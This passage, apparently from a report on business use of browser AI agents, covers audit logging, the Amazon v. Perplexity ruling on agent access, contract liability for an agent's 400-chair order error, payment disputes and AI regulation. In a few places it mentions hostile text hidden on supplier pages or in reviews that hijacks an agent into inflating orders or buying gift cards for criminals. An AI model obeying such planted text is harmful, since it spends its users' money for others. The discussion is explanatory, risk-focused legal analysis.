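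An office can record less without losing the evidence it is most likely to need. It could keep a short record of every action and save full pages only when the agent changes something or an alarm goes off. Software should remove passwords and card numbers before saving anything. The office could encrypt the saved pages, require two people to agree before anyone opens them, and delete them earlier than the action records.

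Saving fewer pages makes an agent's mistakes harder to trace. If an agent misread a price on Monday and placed the order on Thursday, the Monday page may be gone. The office could keep a hash of that page, which would show whether a copy from the supplier matches what the agent received, but nobody can reconstruct the page from the hash. For a price comparison, the office could save every page, since most of them are public. For medical records, it could save a reference to the exact version of the document and leave the content in the hospital's system.

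Deletion also has to cover every copy. Anthropic stores the history of local Cowork sessions on employees' computers, where administrators can't manage or delete it centrally. A hospital that deletes its downloaded transcripts after a month may still have the same patient data on a nurse's laptop.

Giving the agent a separate browser profile solves part of the problem, because the auditor can then read the agent's browsing history without seeing the employee's own.

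### Who is independent enough to audit

An auditor should not operate the agent, sell it or have a stake in its success. The auditor also needs access to the original logs and the freedom to choose the sample, and should report to someone who didn't approve the project. The clerk's manager doesn't meet most of these requirements, especially if the manager approved the orders under review.

The developer knows the product best and can run tests that outsiders can't, but it has an interest in the result. Security companies have a different interest, because the gaps they find help sell their products. Harmonic Security's claims about missing events are still useful, since a customer can check them by running one session and looking at the export.

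Certificates from outside auditors, such as the SOC 2 reports many software companies obtain, cover the developer's controls rather than the customer's workflows, so they can't show whether an office has given its agent too much access to a supplier's account. They may also leave out new products, as OpenAI's did with Atlas.

For low-stakes tasks, a colleague from another department can be independent enough if they draw the sample and report to someone other than the project's manager. A hospital or a public buyer should hire an outside auditor, because patients and bidders have no reason to trust an organisation's judgement of its own agent. The auditor's fee should not depend on the findings. Even an outside auditor may have to rely on logs from the developer, so some evidence should come from suppliers and banks, which keep their own records of what they received.

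## Legal authority, liability and official requirements

If an office's agent orders 400 chairs from a supplier's website, laws that predate browser agents mostly determine whether the agent was allowed to use the site and whether the office has to pay. The supplier's records may prove that the agent placed the order, but they don't settle either question. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity has become the main test of whether a website can keep agents out.

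### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon objected to Perplexity's agent before the Comet browser was on the market. According to *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026), a law firm's analysis of the dispute, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent's traffic. On 31 October 2025, a lawyer for Amazon sent Perplexity a *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), which accused it of using the agent to "covertly intrude" into the store. Amazon sued a few days later.

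Amazon's claims against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Amazon argued that Perplexity's agent entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself and after Amazon had forbidden it. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising.

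On 9 March 2026, federal district judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access, barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data they had obtained there. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

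On 4 August, the appeals court cancelled the injunction. The CFAA applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the judges asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the decision depended on which machine contacts Amazon. Comet requests the pages from the user's own computer, while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send back instructions.

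On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the help of a tool. They said Facebook's earlier win against Power Ventures was different because that company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

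McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges also worried Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They found little evidence that Amazon would suffer irreparable harm. Amazon had argued, among other things, that the agent might not choose the best product or price for a customer.

Rijo's article concludes that no statute lets retailers bar agent traffic, but the ruling is narrower. The court considered two statutes and one agent, at a preliminary stage, and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for a company whose servers contact the website directly. The ruling may therefore offer less protection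 to ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's servers, than to an extension on the clerk's laptop.

Amazon asked for a rehearing in August. It argued that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

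The lawsuit continues in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September and now relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can show that those servers do contact its store directly, its hacking claims could become stronger again. No ruling on the amended complaint had been reported by early December 2026, so Comet's users can continue for now, pending a final decision.

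### The user's permission and the website's

A customer might let an agent into an account even though the website forbids it. Judge Chesney held that the customer's permission did not replace Amazon's. The appeals court found that Perplexity was probably the wrong defendant under the hacking laws, but it did not rule that the customer's permission was enough. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

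PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* describes a section on agents in Amazon's terms. It requires agents to identify themselves at all times and to stay away once Amazon has asked them to stop. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, and showed customers a notice that continued access would violate the terms. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could not see passwords or payment methods.

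If the user is the one who accesses a website, its owner may seek a remedy from the user. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that action against users may be legally more appropriate than action against the developer. Amazon initially suspended some customers' accounts, then reversed that decision. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's article, warns that people could accidentally incur serious legal liability if they had to confirm their permission to visit every website. But he also asks why the law should not support a website owner who has clearly refused access.

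To avoid much of this uncertainty, the office should check each supplier's terms before the clerk's agent signs in, and get written permission if the terms restrict automated access. Losing an account with an important supplier could cost more than the agent saves, even if the supplier never sues.

### Contracts made by software

An order can bind the office even if no one there looked at it. Every US state except New York has adopted a version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a contract without anyone reviewing its actions or the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act protects such contracts from challenges based solely on the software's involvement, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

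Courts usually attribute an automated order to whoever used the software. IAPP reaches a similar result through the principle that people answer for their agents' conduct. But an agent in that legal sense is a person. If an employee ignores instructions and buys 400 chairs, the employer may have a claim against the employee. A browser agent that makes the same mistake has no money and can't be sued, so the employer can seek compensation only from the developer or someone else who contributed to it.

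The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law proposed clearer rules in its 2024 *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an automated action counts as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose. An optional article stops the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. The model law has no legal force in a country until that country adopts it.

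### An order for 400 chairs instead of 40

At $150 a chair, the clerk's order should have cost $6,000 before delivery, but the mistaken order costs $60,000. Under US law, the office could try to cancel it in two ways.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows an individual to undo an error made while dealing with a seller's automated system if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods and not benefit from them. This probably won't help the office, because most checkouts show the quantity before the buyer pays. The rule also covers mistakes made by an individual, so it may not apply if the office's own agent changed the number.

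The ordinary law of mistake is more promising if the supplier had reason to know that something was wrong. A supplier that had just quoted for 40 chairs should probably question an order for 400, but a large online shop that has never dealt with the office may have no reason to. The supplier could also argue that the office knowingly took the risk, since Google warns users that auto browse may put the wrong quantity in a basket.

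The cause of the error also affects who is likely to bear the loss:

| How the order became 400 chairs | Likely position |
|---|---|
| The clerk approved the wrong number | The contract binds the office, unless the law of mistake helps |
| The agent entered the wrong number by itself | Probably the same, because the office chose to use the agent |
| The supplier hid text on its page to increase orders | The office has strong grounds to cancel and claim its losses |
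| A stranger planted the text in a review | The contract may stand if the supplier was unaware, and the stranger may be impossible to find |
| The supplier's system changed 40 to 400 | The office did not order 400, and its log can help to prove this |

Few courts have ruled on mistakes by AI agents, so predictions about liability are based on older law. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate. The software followed fixed instructions, so the majority asked what its programmer had known or believed, and refused to cancel the trades for mistake. That test is hard to apply to an AI agent, which works out its own steps and may act in ways even its developer did not expect.

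Even if the contract stands, the office may not have to pay for all 400 chairs. Suppose it refuses the extra 360 before delivery and the supplier resells them for $130 each, $20 below the contract price. Under US sales law, the supplier's basic loss would be $7,200 (360 × $20), plus its reasonable costs. A supplier with plenty of stock might instead claim its lost profit. If the supplier has made the chairs to order and can't resell them, the office could owe close to the full $54,000 for the extra chairs, so it should contact the supplier immediately.

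### What the developer and the bank will cover

Developers leave most of this risk with their customers. The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 made customers responsible for checking results and capped most claims at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. An office with five subscriptions at $30 a month each would have paid $1,800, far less than a $54,000 loss. Both companies also promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims, but not against losses from a wrong order. A large buyer may be able to negotiate better terms. Consumers have some protections that a contract can't remove, particularly in the UK and the EU.

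A payment dispute won't solve the problem either if the supplier delivers what the order specified. US law generally limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the holder got no benefit. An office that gave its AI agent a card to buy chairs will struggle to argue that the purchase was unauthorised.

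The office has a better argument that a payment was unauthorised if hostile text makes the agent buy gift cards for a criminal. The criminal had no authority to use the card, but the bank may reply that the office authorised the software that placed the order. In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, but a customer who was grossly negligent with a password or other credentials can bear the whole loss. It is unclear when giving such credentials to an agent would count as gross negligence.

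The time limits and procedures for disputing a charge depend on who is paying. A US consumer has 60 days after the card issuer sends the first statement containing a billing error to dispute it in writing. That federal procedure doesn't cover business credit, so an office has to rely on its card contract and the card network's rules. A signed payment mandate showing that the office authorized 40 chairs could strengthen its case.

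### What official texts require before sensitive use

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates a browser agent according to what an organisation uses it for. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, deciding whether people qualify for public benefits and assessing their credit, but not ordering chairs. An agent that only collects documents for a caseworker may fall outside the high-risk rules, unless it profiles people.

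The Act places most duties on the provider, usually the developer, and fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. But an employer may legally become the provider if it takes a general-purpose agent that isn't classed as high-risk and changes its intended purpose to screening applicants. It would then be responsible for risk management, technical documentation and testing, much of which requires information that only the developer has.

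These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to extend the deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products, and adds that the delay is meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply.

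The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt its minimum practices and must stop using high-impact systems that don't comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum doesn't bind private companies.

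The table compares these rules with Singapore's framework for agentic AI and with UK law and guidance.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | US memorandum M-25-21, high-impact uses | Singapore's framework | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding from December 2027 for listed uses | Binding on federal agencies | Voluntary | Data protection law is binding; cyber security guidance is advice |
| Risk assessment | Providers manage risks throughout the system's life; public bodies and some companies also assess effects on people's rights | An impact assessment before use | Assess the task and limit the agent's access before use | An impact assessment if processing personal data is likely to create a high risk |
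| Human oversight | Trained people with the authority to intervene | Trained staff, human oversight and a way for people to appeal | Human approval at important points | Human intervention on request for significant automated decisions |
| Logging | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Continuous monitoring, without a detailed standard for action logs | Log and monitor the agent's behaviour | The National Cyber Security Centre advises logging inputs, outputs and tool use |
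| Testing | Before release, against defined measures | Before use, in conditions close to real ones | Before use, including how the agent uses its tools | Regular tests of security measures, where appropriate to the risk |
| Incident reporting | Providers report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | No separate public reporting system for AI; agencies' security rules apply | Plans for handling failures, with no duty to report to a regulator | Most breaches of personal data within 72 hours |

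None of the binding texts in the table has specific rules for browser agents. Singapore's framework comes closer, because it covers agents' access to outside systems and distinguishes read access from write access. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre directly addresses hostile text in web pages, but only as advice.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the technical gaps. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and covers AI in general. In early 2026, NIST asked for evidence on securing AI agents, launched an initiative on standards for them and proposed work on identifying and authorising them. Such standards could eventually help a supplier verify whose agent is using its checkout, but an office has no new legal duty because of a request for evidence or a proposal.

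European organisations must meet data protection rules now, even though the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires impact assessments for high-risk processing, suitable security and, in most cases, notice of a personal data breach within 72 hours. An employer that lets an agent read job applications, for example, has to meet these duties.

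### How long to keep records

Developers may keep an agent's logs for only 30 days, but the law often requires an organisation to keep evidence for years.

| Record or claim | Period |
|---|---|
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act | At least six months, once the duty applies |
| Records that explain a UK public buyer's decisions | Generally three years after it signs the contract |
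| A public buyer's procurement documents under EU rules | At least three years after the award |
| Policies and other documents required by HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Six years |
| Time to sue over a sale of goods in most US states | Usually four years |
| Time to sue over an ordinary contract in England | Usually six years |

The last two are deadlines for lawsuits and don't require anyone to keep records. An office that deletes its log of the chair order after six months may still face a claim about the order three years later, with no evidence of what the agent saw. However, data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, which is another reason to delete saved pages before the action records.

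### Whether existing law is enough

Under existing law, a company can't escape liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer the chatbot had misinformed. Contract law can bind an office to an order its agent places, and privacy law applies no matter how a patient's record leaks. People who think existing law is sufficient can also argue that new rules written for today's products might soon become outdated.

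Laws that reach too far are also a concern. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and two civil liberties groups urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the hacking laws. The judges agreed that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

The opposing argument is that existing law often assigns the loss to someone who could not have prevented it. An office can't inspect the model that changed its order from 40 chairs to 400. The developer can, but it has capped its liability. The European Commission proposed rules in 2022 to make some claims over harm from AI easier to prove, then withdrew them in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property, not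 an office for chairs it didn't want.

The clearest gaps in the law concern hijacking and access to websites. Older law covers an agent that simply orders the wrong quantity, even if the result is harsh. It is much less clear who should pay when a stranger's review hijacks an agent that the user, the developer and the shop all helped to deploy at the checkout. Goldman describes the point at which a developer becomes legally responsible for access as "undefined and currently invisible".

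Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an office and its supplier can agree on a procedure for detecting errors, such as a phone call to confirm any order for more than 100 chairs. If the office follows the procedure and the supplier ships 400 chairs without calling, the office can cancel the mistaken order, provided the call would have revealed the error.
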